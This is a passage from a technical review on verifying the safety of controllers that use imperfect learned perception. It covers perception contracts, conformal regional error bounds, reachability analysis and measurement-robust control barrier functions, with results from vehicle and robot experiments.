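M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the contract holds, the preimage always contains the true state. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let x be the true state and y the output. Since the contract holds, y ∈ M(x).
2. By the definition of the preimage, x ∈ M⁻¹(y).

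Suppose the corridor estimator's error is at most 0.1 + 0.5|x| metres, where x is the true position relative to the centre line, and it reads 0.6 m. Evaluating the bound at the reading gives 0.4 m, which would put x between 0.2 m and 1.0 m. The preimage contains every x for which |0.6 − x| ≤ 0.1 + 0.5|x|, which gives a range from 0.33 m to 1.4 m. At 1.4 m the bound is 0.8 m, just enough error to produce a reading of 0.6 m. Evaluating the bound at the reading therefore misses the states between 1.0 m and 1.4 m, which are the ones closest to the wall.

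This is useful only if the contract is tight. The largest correct contract for the corridor allows a reading of zero anywhere in R, so the controller cannot use that reading to narrow down where in R the vehicle is.

In the fog example, the preimage of "100 m" contains both the empty road and the lorry 40 m ahead in fog, so a car that allows for every state in the preimage won't wrongly treat the road as clear. But the preimage is the same on a clear day, so the car would also slow down on every empty road. To avoid this, the output must include information that distinguishes the two cases, such as visibility. Sun and colleagues, who model errors with Gaussian processes, note that their search for a safe controller can fail when very different states lead to the same output. Their algorithm then lists the outputs responsible, which shows engineers where the perception needs to improve.

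### Correcting a car's perception as it drives

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its lane and follows another vehicle at a safe distance. YOLO detects the vehicle ahead and LaneNet detects the lane. Calculating the preimage directly was too complex, so they trained a *Bayesian neural network* to approximate it. The weights of such a network are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so sampling them repeatedly gives a range of outputs for the same input. They trained and validated the network on 5,000 pairs of true states and observations from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather settings.

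At each step, the correction works as follows:

1. YOLO and LaneNet estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, the offset from the lane centre and the angle to the lane.
2. The Bayesian network samples a set of true states that could have produced these estimates.
3. The software scores the risk of each state in the set. For each of the three quantities, it divides a weight by the distance to the unsafe limit, and the largest result is the risk.
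4. The controller acts as if the riskiest state that is still in R were the true one.

In the fog example, the controller would brake for the lorry if the sampled set included it.

The tests combined three roads, six weather settings and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real perception, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios and left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45 (73%), and the clear-weather scenarios remained safe.

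| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Recovered by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 33 |

The recovered runs took 2.8% longer on average than the same runs with perfect perception, and none took more than 5.2% longer, so the correction did not achieve safety by slowing the car drastically. But Miao and colleagues did not compare it with a simpler remedy, such as a larger fixed safety margin in bad weather, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required using a preimage.

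### Why 12 scenarios still failed

The theorem behind the method guarantees safety under two main assumptions. The first is that the contract holds, so that the set of possible states contains the true one. Miao and colleagues found violations of this assumption in the logs and attribute the 12 failures (27%) to them. On test data, the sampled set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, 50 observations in a row would be correct 1% of the time.

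Part of the problem is that a Bayesian network learns which states are likely given an output, while the preimage contains every state that could produce that output. If one in a thousand "empty road" reports is made when a lorry is hidden, 100 samples from a perfectly trained network would miss the lorry about 90% of the time.

This is probably not the whole explanation. With so many misses, some of the recovered runs almost certainly violated the assumption too. The controllers were tested on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same perception software, but nine of the failures occurred with Pure Pursuit, three with Stanley and none with the kinematic controller. So the outcome also depended on how the controller responded to the corrected state.

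The second assumption is that a command that keeps the riskiest state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. This is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for the shortest possible gap also brakes hard enough for a longer one. It is doubtful for steering. Suppose the corridor vehicle could be 0.9 m to the left of the centre line or 0.8 m to the right. The riskiest state is the one on the left, so the controller steers 0.45 m to the right. If the vehicle was actually on the right, it ends up 1.25 m from the centre line, outside R. Miao and colleagues don't report whether this caused any of the failures, but it could have, even with a perfect preimage.

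Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this assumption by allowing a command only if it is safe for every state in the set. In the example, the vehicle could move at most 0.1 m to the left or 0.2 m to the right, so it would drive almost straight ahead. They build the set by conformal prediction and apply the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. The aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with a method that assumed perfect perception.

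The stricter rule sometimes leaves no allowed command, and the system then has to stop or hand over to a person. The rule also guarantees only that a safe continuation probably exists after the next command if perception is perfect from then on. Even this requires calibration data that match the states the aircraft meets while following the rule, and the rule itself changes which states those are.

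### What tests of conformance can miss

Nobody can prove conformance for a real camera, which is a serious objection to all these methods. As Astorga and colleagues note, no formal specification defines which images correspond to which true state. Engineers have to rely on tests, which cover only the environmental factors that someone thought to vary. Miao and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of factors to experts.

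Software can at least search the factors on the list. Li, Yang and colleagues studied an automated landing system that guides an aircraft to the runway from 2,300 m away. Their algorithm learns a contract from samples and narrows the set of environments until it either proves the landing safe in those that remain or finds one where the landing fails. The dangerous conditions it found included a sun low on the horizon. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to find the conditions in which a system remains stable.

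These proofs depend on a measured conformance rate. By the inequality that Li, Yang and colleagues use, about 23,000 samples are enough for 99% confidence that the true rate is at most one percentage point below the measured one. But the inequality applies to a contract fixed in advance, and their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. A valid test would need new samples, for the same reason that calibration needs data that did not influence the regions.

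An error bound can be used when the true state is unknown if it is computed from quantities that are available. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) describes a test of this approach on a real quadcopter that had to find and land on a pad. The contract takes the quadcopter's own position and the camera's estimate, both available in flight, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. If the ellipsoid is small enough, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it moves closer and measures again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that treated every estimate as correct succeeded in only one.

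In a separate test under the training conditions, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position in only 0.19% of measurements. The researchers then increased the camera's software buffer from one image to five, which made the images lag further behind the position data. The miss rate rose to 11.05%. An expert listing environmental factors would probably think of fog and low sun before buffer length. Engineers therefore need to repeat the conformance tests after any change to the camera or its software, even if the weather and the neural network stay the same.

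## Verifying a controller with a separate error bound for each region

Engineers can also use an error profile before deployment to check whether a fixed controller is safe. The check works with sets of true states, so they don't need to look up an error bound from a state estimate. *Reachability analysis* computes the reachable set for each time step, which holds every state that the allowed errors could lead to. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe as long as the errors stay within their bounds.

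### Computing the reachable sets

In the corridor loop, the next distance from the centre line is 0.5x − 0.5e. Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.4 m of the line, and the error is at most 0.1 m in states up to 0.5 m from the line and at most 0.8 m beyond that. If we apply the larger bound everywhere, the vehicle could be 0.6 m from the line after one step, 0.7 m after two and eventually almost 0.8 m. With separate bounds, the vehicle is at most 0.25 m from the line after one step, and this maximum then shrinks towards 0.1 m. The larger bound never applies because the vehicle never enters the region with large errors.

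If the vehicle can start up to 0.6 m from the line, the starting set lies in both regions and the verifier has to split it. The inner part moves to within 0.3 m of the line. The outer part can reach 0.7 m, so it crosses the boundary and the verifier has to split it again. The verifier follows each part, called a *branch*, separately.

A reachable set must include every state the system can reach, but it may also include states the system can't reach, and these extra states tend to accumulate. For example, if x is between −0.4 and 0.4, a program that treats the two terms of x − 0.5x as unrelated calculates a range of −0.6 to 0.6, although the true range is −0.2 to 0.2. Verisig, a verification tool, reduces this problem with *Taylor models*, which represent a set by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial preserves the fact that both terms contain the same x.

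### From recorded runs to regional bounds

Waite and colleagues introduced *state-dependent conformal prediction* to obtain the bounds from recorded runs. Geng and colleagues extended it to regions in several variables and to unequal failure rates. The method has five steps:

1. Record independent runs of the closed loop, including the true states and the component's outputs.
2. Use some of the runs to divide the state space into M regions. Give each region i a *failure budget* aᵢ, so that the budgets add up to the total failure rate a, such as 0.05.
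3. In each remaining run that enters region i, find the largest error that occurred inside the region. This is the run's score for that region.
4. Sort the n scores for the region. The error bound bᵢ is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − aᵢ)⌉.
5. Give the verifier the M bounds, the physics and the controller, and compute the reachable sets.

The score covers a whole run because independent runs are exchangeable, while the errors at successive steps depend on one another and so are not. If a run leaves a region and comes back, one score covers both visits.

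### Why the guarantee covers a whole run

Let Fᵢ be the event that, at some step of a new run, the state is in region i and the error exceeds bᵢ. Conformal prediction ensures that P(Fᵢ) ≤ aᵢ. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. This is the *union bound*, and it gives

P(some error exceeds its bound) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M = a

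The reachable sets contain every state that the system can reach with errors inside the bounds. If the state leaves its reachable set at some step, at least one earlier error must have exceeded its bound. This happens with probability at most a, so the whole run stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 1 − a.

### How many runs the bounds need

A finite error bound for a region requires n ≥ 1/aᵢ − 1, where n is the number of runs that enter the region and aᵢ is the region's budget. A single region with a budget of 5% therefore needs at least 19 runs. If seven regions share the 5% equally, each has a budget of 1/140 and needs at least 139 runs that enter it. With fewer, the bound is infinite, so the verifier has to allow for any output from the component in that region.

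A run counts for every region it enters, so 139 runs are enough if each one passes through all seven regions. If only 10% of runs enter one of the regions, the engineer needs about 1,390 runs.

Splitting the budget also makes each bound more extreme. With 1,500 runs and a 5% budget, the bound for a single region is the 75th largest score, but if seven regions share the budget, the bound for each is its 10th largest score. More regions help only if the benefit of separating large errors from small ones outweighs this effect.

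Bounds that vary with time have the same problem. Splitting the 5% equally among 90 time steps would require 1,799 runs. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids the split by giving each time step t a weight cₜ. The score of a run is its largest weighted error, and a single conformal limit q on this score gives a bound of q/cₜ at each step. An optimizer chooses the weights using separate runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that a similar method could work for regions, which would avoid the union bound.

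### Visiting a region and failing there

The event Fᵢ requires a run to enter region i and then break its bound, so

P(Fᵢ) = P(visit) × P(failure given a visit)

If only 1% of runs enter a region, P(Fᵢ) is at most 1%, no matter how badly the component performs there. The component could break its bound on every visit and still stay within a 5% budget. With a budget of 1/140, it could break the bound on 71% of visits. If the region is a stretch of corridor with a glass wall, most runs are unaffected, but the guarantee offers little protection to the vehicles that go there.

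The result depends on how the method scores runs that never enter the region. If only 1% of runs enter it and the rest score zero, an allowed failure rate of 5% produces a bound of zero metres, which satisfies P(Fᵢ) ≤ 0.05 but is useless when a run does enter the region. Geng and colleagues score only the runs that enter, which limits the failure rate *given a visit* to aᵢ. This is stronger than the guarantee in their theorem, but it takes more data. For this region, getting 139 visits would take about 13,900 runs.

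Even a limit on failures per visit averages over all the ways of passing through the region. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) instead divides the state space into small cells and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each one. These probabilities don't depend on how often runs visit a cell, although a rarely visited cell has a wide interval.

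### Choosing the regions and sharing the budget

Computing reachable sets takes hours, so the search for good regions uses a quicker measure. Geng and colleagues minimize

L = Σ nᵢ bᵢ Tᵢ

where the sum runs over the regions and nᵢ is the number of recorded states in region i. Tᵢ adds up γᵗ over those states, with t the time step of each and γ slightly below 1. The number of states enters through both nᵢ and Tᵢ, so a region with twice as many states counts about four times as much.

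The factor γᵗ gives early steps more weight, because an early error widens all the later sets. With γ = 0.9, a state at step 22 has about a tenth the weight of one at the start. When Waite and colleagues added this factor to a search for seven regions, the widest reachable set shrank from 0.145 to 0.115 and the computing time fell by 45%.

L does not include the distance to unsafe states, so a narrow strip beside a wall adds little to L if runs seldom enter it, even if the proof's success depends on the strip's error bound.

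The regions are boxes, formed by cuts along each state variable. A *genetic algorithm* starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, with the total budget split equally among the regions in each set. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the half with the lowest L and replaces the other half with new candidates. Each new candidate combines the cuts and budgets of two good candidates, with some changed at random. The placement of the cuts strongly affects the result. When Waite and colleagues used regions of equal width instead, the widest reachable set was 0.230 with four regions and 0.520 with five.

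Unequal budgets can reduce L further. If the largest errors in a region are all close to 0.02 m, cutting its budget barely raises its bound. The algorithm can then give the spare budget to a region where a few runs have very large errors, which lowers the bound there. The guarantee for a whole run is unchanged, but more of the permitted failures occur in the region with the largest errors. If that region is beside a wall, an engineer may prefer equal budgets and a larger L.

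Some boxes contain no recorded states. Geng and colleagues merge each of these with the neighbouring region that has the smallest bound. If they do this before calibration, the guarantee for whole runs still holds, because few runs enter these boxes. But there is no evidence about the component's accuracy in those states, so the small bound could be badly wrong there.

### Merging branches

The number of branches can grow each time a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions. Waite and colleagues delete a branch when another one contains it. With seven regions, this cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the sets.

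Geng and colleagues also limit the number of branches. When a step exceeds the limit, their algorithm groups branches whose midpoints are close together and replaces each group with one set that contains them all. Merging the intervals 0.1–0.5 and 0.2–0.6 adds no extra states, but merging 0.1–0.2 and 0.7–0.8 adds everything in between, including states the system can't reach. Merging never hides a real danger, because the new set contains all the original ones, but the extra states can make a safe controller look unsafe.

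They varied the limit for a small racing car:

| Branch limit | Total area of reachable sets | Verified distance from wall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

The car comes closest to the wall just after a corner, when there are still few branches. Raising the branch limit above 100 therefore only shrinks the sets later in the run. An engineer who only needs to check whether the car can hit the wall could use a limit of 100, which takes half the computing time of a limit of 300.

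### Results on two vehicles

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from an image. Geng and colleagues blurred the images to test the method under conditions missing from the network's training data, and the network's errors varied strongly with the car's position. They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, and used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the error bounds and 2,000 to test the bounds.

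| Error bounds | Total width of reachable sets | Computing time | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.496 | 96 hours | 95.2% |
| Three regions | 6.016 | 100 hours | 96.1% |
| Four regions | 5.254 | 111 hours | 95.2% |
| Seven regions | 4.360 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By time step (Cleaveland and colleagues) | 5.508 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Each row shows the version with the smallest total width. Using seven regions reduced the width by 21% compared with the time-based bounds, but the computation took about five times as long. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than with the best time-based bounds. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

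The starting positions weaken the guarantee in this test. The calibration runs started anywhere from −0.55 to −0.45, but Waite and colleagues' main comparison computed reachable sets only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49. The 200 small intervals that Geng and colleagues verified have the same total width. The 5% of runs that may break a bound could all start in this middle fifth, where they would make up 25% of the runs, so the theorem guarantees only 75% for those starts. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, since both used the same starts.

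The second test simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner using lidar. The best regional bounds, with nine regions, gave a total area of 2.456 m², only 0.5% smaller than the 2.469 m² from the best time-based bounds. The verified distance from the wall was 20.95 cm, against at most 19.99 cm with time-based bounds, and computing times were similar. With only four regions, the regional method did worse on both measures, with a verified distance below 17 cm.

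These figures compare the best of twelve regional versions with the best of three time-based ones, which favours the regional method. The gain in distance is more convincing than the gain in area, because every version with at least five regions verified more than 20 cm. The nine-region version's bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, compared with about 95% for the time-based bounds. Geng and colleagues attribute this extra coverage to the union bound. Scoring only the runs that enter a region probably contributes too, because a run that skips a region cannot violate that region's bound.

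The advantage may be small because the runs were similar. All the cars had the same throttle setting and started in a box no more than 1 m long. At the model's steady speed of 2.4 m/s, a car covers 1 m in about four time steps, so elapsed time is a good guide to position. Regional bounds should help more when speeds vary widely, but this test doesn't show that.

### Working backwards from failure

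*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backward from the unsafe states to find every state from which some allowed sequence of errors leads to one of them. Suppose the corridor walls are 1 m from the centre line and the error can be up to 1.2 m everywhere. After one step, a vehicle x m from the line can be up to 0.5x + 0.6 m from it. The vehicle could hit a wall in one step from 0.8 m or more, within two steps from 0.4 m or more, and within three steps from anywhere. If the error is at most 0.9 m, the vehicle can never hit a wall.

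The standard method assumes that the controller knows the true state and chooses the best command. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts it to a fixed controller that acts on estimates. The paper treats the physics, controller and estimator as one system whose only inputs are estimation errors and outside disturbances. Working backwards from the final time, its software calculates how close the system could come to failure from each state on a grid under the worst possible inputs. If the controller is a neural network, the software first bounds the commands the network could give under any allowed error. Using these bounds can make a safe state look unsafe, but not the reverse.

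One test used an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s along a runway extending 10 m to each side of its centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set. That percentage applies to individual errors, and each run contains many. If the network made 200 independent estimates in 20 seconds, all of them would be within the bounds in only about 53% of runs. The 95% guarantee for whole runs could therefore be much stronger than 99.68% coverage of individual errors.

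In a second test, a rover drove in the dark, and its position error could grow by 0.1 m in each direction for every second since it last used its headlights. Ten thousand random simulations from each grid state missed many of the unsafe states that the backward calculation found, because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way.

The backward calculation can also be more precise than methods that track simple shapes. Lin and colleagues compared it with NNV, a verification tool that tracks such shapes, on a simpler rover problem with a neural controller. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as the backward calculation's for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The disadvantage of the backward calculation is that its grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six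 need a trillion.

Lin and colleagues used bounds that were constant or grew with time, but their method would also work with a separate bound for each region. Each grid point belongs to one region, so the software could look up that region's bound without splitting any sets.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, make the estimate and its uncertainty part of the state. In one simulation, a car locates itself by a beacon whose noise grows with distance, so the uncertainty in its position estimate depends on its route. A safety filter takes over the steering when the car gets too close to danger. With a standard filter that treated the estimate as the true state, the car hit an obstacle in 61.3% of 2,000 runs. With the new filter, there were no collisions. A filter with a fixed margin for the worst uncertainty also prevented all collisions, but it intervened in 49%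 of time steps, compared with 29% for the new filter.

The guarantee of at least 98.9% safety applies to each instant, not to a whole run. It requires normally distributed errors and a correct estimate of their spread. A grid was impractical with nine variables, so a neural network approximated the safe set. Errors in that approximation could weaken the guarantee further.

Another approach models the camera instead of using error bounds. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) trains a network to generate the image for each state under a range of physical conditions, such as lighting. A verifier then checks the controller against every image the network can generate. On an emergency-braking problem with colour images, the verifier proved safety or found a failure in over 80% of the state space. The result covers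 rare conditions as fully as common ones, but it applies to the real car only if the generated images match what a real camera would see.

### Calibration data from the same controller

Waite and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both require calibration runs that use the controller under verification. Regional bounds need these runs too, even though they describe how accurate the component is in each place, because each score is the largest error during a run's time in the region and so depends on how long the run stays there. Suppose the error has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound at each step, independently of other steps. It will then exceed the bound on about 2% of visits if the controller crosses the region in two steps, and on almost 10% if the controller takes ten.

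With data from the right controller, an engineer could also count the failures directly. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) derives a distribution for the probability of a safe run from the number of failures in new runs. If none of 1,500 runs fails, this method gives 95% confidence that at least 99.8% of future runs are safe. It is simpler than computing reachable sets, needs no model of the physics, and gives a higher figure than 95%. Reachability analysis, however, proves that every run within the error bounds is safe, including combinations of starting state and errors that never occurred in the recordings. It can also help an engineer find the region whose bound makes a proof fail.

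An engineer who then changes the controller to fix the problem can no longer rely on the old bounds. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*. In the paper, a robot adds a safety margin based on its errors in predicting how others will move. The others react to the robot's new behaviour, which changes those errors.

Several methods allow for such a change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old bound to cover the largest change in the scores that the new controller could cause. Another method reweights the old runs according to how likely they are under the new controller, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the probability ratios this requires are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions. *Perceive With Confidence* calibrates an object detector so that its guarantee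 still holds when a planner changes which states a robot visits.

Repeated recalibration does not always solve the problem. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, under one such method, the data provably settle into a stable distribution eventually, but coverage is not guaranteed after each update. A method that adjusts its bounds during operation guarantees only the long-run average failure rate. The simplest solution is to record new runs after every change to the controller, which takes at least 139 runs through each region when seven regions share a 5% budget equally.

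## Designing the controller around the error profile

Verification checks a controller that has already been designed. An engineer who knows the error profile in advance can also design the controller around it, either by widening the safety margin only where the component's errors are large or by steering the system towards states where those errors are small.

### Control barrier functions

The first approach usually starts from a *control barrier function*, a function h(x) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose x is a vehicle's distance from the corridor wall, the vehicle must stay at least 0.2 m away, and the command u is its speed away from the wall. Then h(x) = x − 0.2 is a suitable function. The controller may only give commands for which

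dh/dt ≥ −κh(x)

where κ is a positive constant, here 1 per second. At 1.2 m from the wall, the vehicle may approach it at up to 1 m/s. At 0.3 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.2 m it is zero, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set never leaves it. For h to count as a control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one command that meets the condition.

In many systems, dh/dt has the form p(x) + q(x)u, where p(x) is the rate at which h changes without any command and q(x) is how much each unit of command adds to that rate. A *safety filter* takes the command that an existing controller proposes and finds the nearest one that meets the condition. The controller can therefore be of any kind, including a neural network.

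### A margin for measurement error

Because the filter has only an estimate x̂ of the state, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the barrier condition with a stricter one on the estimate:

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u − ε(y)(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −κh(x̂)

Here y is the measurement, such as an image, and ε(y) is a bound on the distance between x̂ and the true state. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the steepest slopes of p, κh and q. The subtracted term bounds how much the original condition could change between x̂ and any state within ε(y) of it. A command that passes this test at x̂ therefore meets the original condition at the true state. The term grows with |u| because a stronger command magnifies any difference between its effect at x̂ and its effect at the true state.

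In the corridor, p is 0 and q is 1 everywhere, so L₁ and L₃ are 0 and L₂ is 1. The condition becomes u ≥ −(x̂ − 0.2 − ε), which has the same effect as moving the wall ε metres closer. For estimator A, whose error is 0.10 m, the filter keeps the estimated distance at 0.30 m or more.

The theorem allows ε to vary with the measurement, provided it has no sudden jumps. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* describes the method as relying on a "fixed global worst-case bound". The experiments do use such a bound, but the theorem does not require one. The first version of estimator B has an error of 0.82 m beside the wall and 0.02 m elsewhere. With a constant bound of 0.82 m, a vehicle with a reading of 2 m can approach the wall at no more than 0.98 m/s. If readings of 2 m come only from mid-corridor, a variable bound raises that limit to 1.78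 m/s.

The assumption that each measurement comes from only one state is more limiting. It excludes the case of the lorry hidden in fog, because an empty foggy road could produce the same image.

Dean and colleagues also turn the condition into a requirement on the component. The filter can find a safe command for state x if the error bound there is below

ε̄(x) = the larger of |q(x)|/(2L₃) and (p(x) + κh(x))/(2(L₁ + L₂))

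The first quantity is large when commands have a strong and predictable effect. The second is large when the system would stay safe without any command, which is typical deep inside the safe set. Suppose the error at x is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training images from states within a distance γ, and L and σ are constants. The engineer then needs

n > (σ/(ε̄(x) − Lγ))²

A state where the difference in the brackets is half as large requires four times as many images. An engineer can therefore collect dense data only where the controller tolerates little error, instead of sampling the whole state space on an even grid.

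In the paper's simulation, a Segway had to keep its tilt and tilt rate within limits while a model trained on 800 images estimated its position and tilt. With a constant error bound of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set, while a standard barrier filter did not. The evidence is thin, since the paper shows only one run of each filter, and the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound. Implementations also often let the filter violate the safety condition, at a high penalty, when no command satisfies it, which weakens the guarantee.

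### Margins from a belief

A bound on the worst error is unnecessary if the controller tracks a *belief*, which is a probability distribution for the state. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for this, updates a mean m and a standard deviation s with each measurement. A *belief control barrier function* applies the barrier condition to the belief instead of the state. If a vehicle must keep its position below 5, for example, and the accepted risk is 0.1%, the function is

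h = 5 − m − 3.37s

This is zero or more when the average of the worst 0.1% of possible positions is within the limit. This condition is slightly stricter than requiring a 99.9% probability of safety, which needs only 3.09 standard deviations.

Earlier belief barrier functions assumed measurement noise with a fixed spread. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* uses a Kalman filter for errors that grow in proportion to the measured quantity. This filter gives less weight to a measurement when it expects more noise, so the uncertainty in the state estimate stays larger and the vehicle keeps a wider margin. A new measurement can still move the belief out of its safe set, even if every command has met the barrier condition, so the theory bounds the probability of this happening at each update.

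In 100 simulated runs, a vehicle headed for position 6 with a limit at 5. With the new filter, the vehicle came as close as 4.96 without crossing the limit. With the standard filter, it stopped at 4.64 because the filter overestimated its position. In a second test, a vehicle followed a winding path between two limits. About 14% of runs failed with the standard filter, and none failed with the new one.

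Most of this improvement probably comes from correcting a bias. The simulated sensor read 10% too high on average, with a spread of only 0.1% in the first test and 1% in the second. The new filter used these figures, while the standard filter assumed no bias. A fairer comparison would have corrected for the bias in both filters. The noise model is also restrictive, because an error proportional to the measurement cannot describe a sensor that is inaccurate only along one stretch in the middle of a corridor.

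### Margins that react to unfamiliar inputs

Both methods depend on a profile measured in advance, which may be wrong for inputs unlike the training data. *ATOM-CBF* keeps the measurement-robust condition but sets its bound during operation:

ε(y) = φ × U(y)

U(y) is a score for how unfamiliar the input is, and φ is the largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data. The bound φ × U(y) resembles the conformal bound q × s, but uses the largest ratio instead of the 95% limit. The researchers tried two scores. One is the disagreement among several networks. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and compares that network's sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data.

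They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from the lidar scans of a model racing car, and then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each row of the table covers 1,000 simulated runs:

| Safety filter | Obstacles | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Round | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard | Unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | Unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
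| Adaptive, several networks | Unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

There were no collisions, even though the bounds often failed. With SCOD, the margin covered the true error in distance only 21% of the time and the true error in angle 54% of the time. Many of the errors may have been harmless, such as placing an obstacle closer than it was. The method therefore worked well on these obstacles but has no guarantee for others.

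The results also depend on a few calibration cases. The researchers excluded cases whose score was more than one standard deviation from the mean. When they widened this range to five standard deviations, φ for distance more than doubled, and the car reached its goal in only 28% of runs. The cases responsible had scores near zero but noticeable errors. Excluding them makes the filter practical, but they show that the network can be wrong about an input that seems familiar, and the method cannot detect this failure.

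In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot faced an unfamiliar obstacle in a washed-out scene. It collided in 97% of runs under the standard filter and in none under the adaptive one. The robot had no goal to reach in this test, so a filter that stopped it would have done just as well. Neither test included a filter with a larger constant margin, which might also have prevented the collisions.

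### Margins that vary from place to place

A wide margin can stop a robot from passing through a gap large enough for it. The master's thesis *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) reduces the margin in three ways.

The first is a local error bound. The filter finds every state within the global error bound of the estimate and uses the worst local error among them. Estimator B has a global bound of 0.82 m, so a reading of 2.5 m means the true distance is between 1.68 m and 3.32 m. If large errors occur only within half a metre of the wall, the filter can safely use a bound of 0.02 m.

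The second change replaces the global slopes L₁, L₂ and L₃ with slopes for the part of the state space the robot can reach in the next two steps. The third adds a supervisor that acts when the robot gets stuck near an obstacle. It lowers the margin by ignoring the steepest of the sampled slopes, and it also reduces the speed limit.

In simulation, a square robot one metre wide had to pass through gaps between obstacles. The thesis measures how much free space the filter required beyond the robot's diagonal:

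| Filter | Row of gaps | Cluttered space |
|---|---|---|
| Global error bound and slopes | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
| Local error bound, global slopes | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
| All three changes | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

The local error bound accounts for 83% of the reduction in the first setting and 91% in the second. But only the robot with all three changes reached its goal. The worst-case guarantee no longer applies once the supervisor ignores any slopes, so it does not hold for that robot in the narrow gaps, where the obstacles are closest. None of the robots collided, but each version had only three runs in each setting.

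The error bound isn't absolute either, because it is set at three standard deviations, which in two dimensions covers 98.9% of normally distributed errors. With 50 independent estimates per second, an error could exceed the bound about once every two seconds. When van Dolderen raised the largest noise level by half, the robot got stuck again. A local margin therefore helps only if the component is accurate enough near the gap.

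### The light-dark problem

A safety filter reacts to the error at the system's current state and doesn't plan a route to states where the error is smaller. The standard test for such planning is the *light-dark problem*, which Platt, Tedrake and colleagues used in 2010. In it, a robot has to reach a goal in a dark area, where its position sensor is poor, but can first visit a lit area, where the sensor is accurate.

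Suppose a robot's position error in the dark can be 0.5 m, and it must drive through a doorway with 0.3 m of clearance on each side. The direct route can't be guaranteed safe, because the error can exceed the clearance. A longer route passes a lamp, where the error drops to 0.1 m, and then grows by 0.03 m for each metre the robot drives. If the lamp is 4 m from the doorway, the error is 0.22 m on arrival, so the robot can pass safely.

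A controller that plans as if its estimates were exact won't detour to the lamp for a better view. In classical control theory, this kind of planning is optimal if the physics is linear, the noise has a fixed spread and the cost is quadratic, so an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately. This *separation principle* holds because the commands don't affect the size of the estimation error. When the error depends on the state, the commands do affect it, because they determine where the system takes its next measurements. Designing the two parts separately then ignores the benefit of moving to where measurements are more accurate.

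### Planning the path and the feedback together

VISION-SLS, the method of Leeman and colleagues, plans the path and the response to measurements in a single optimization. It has four parts.

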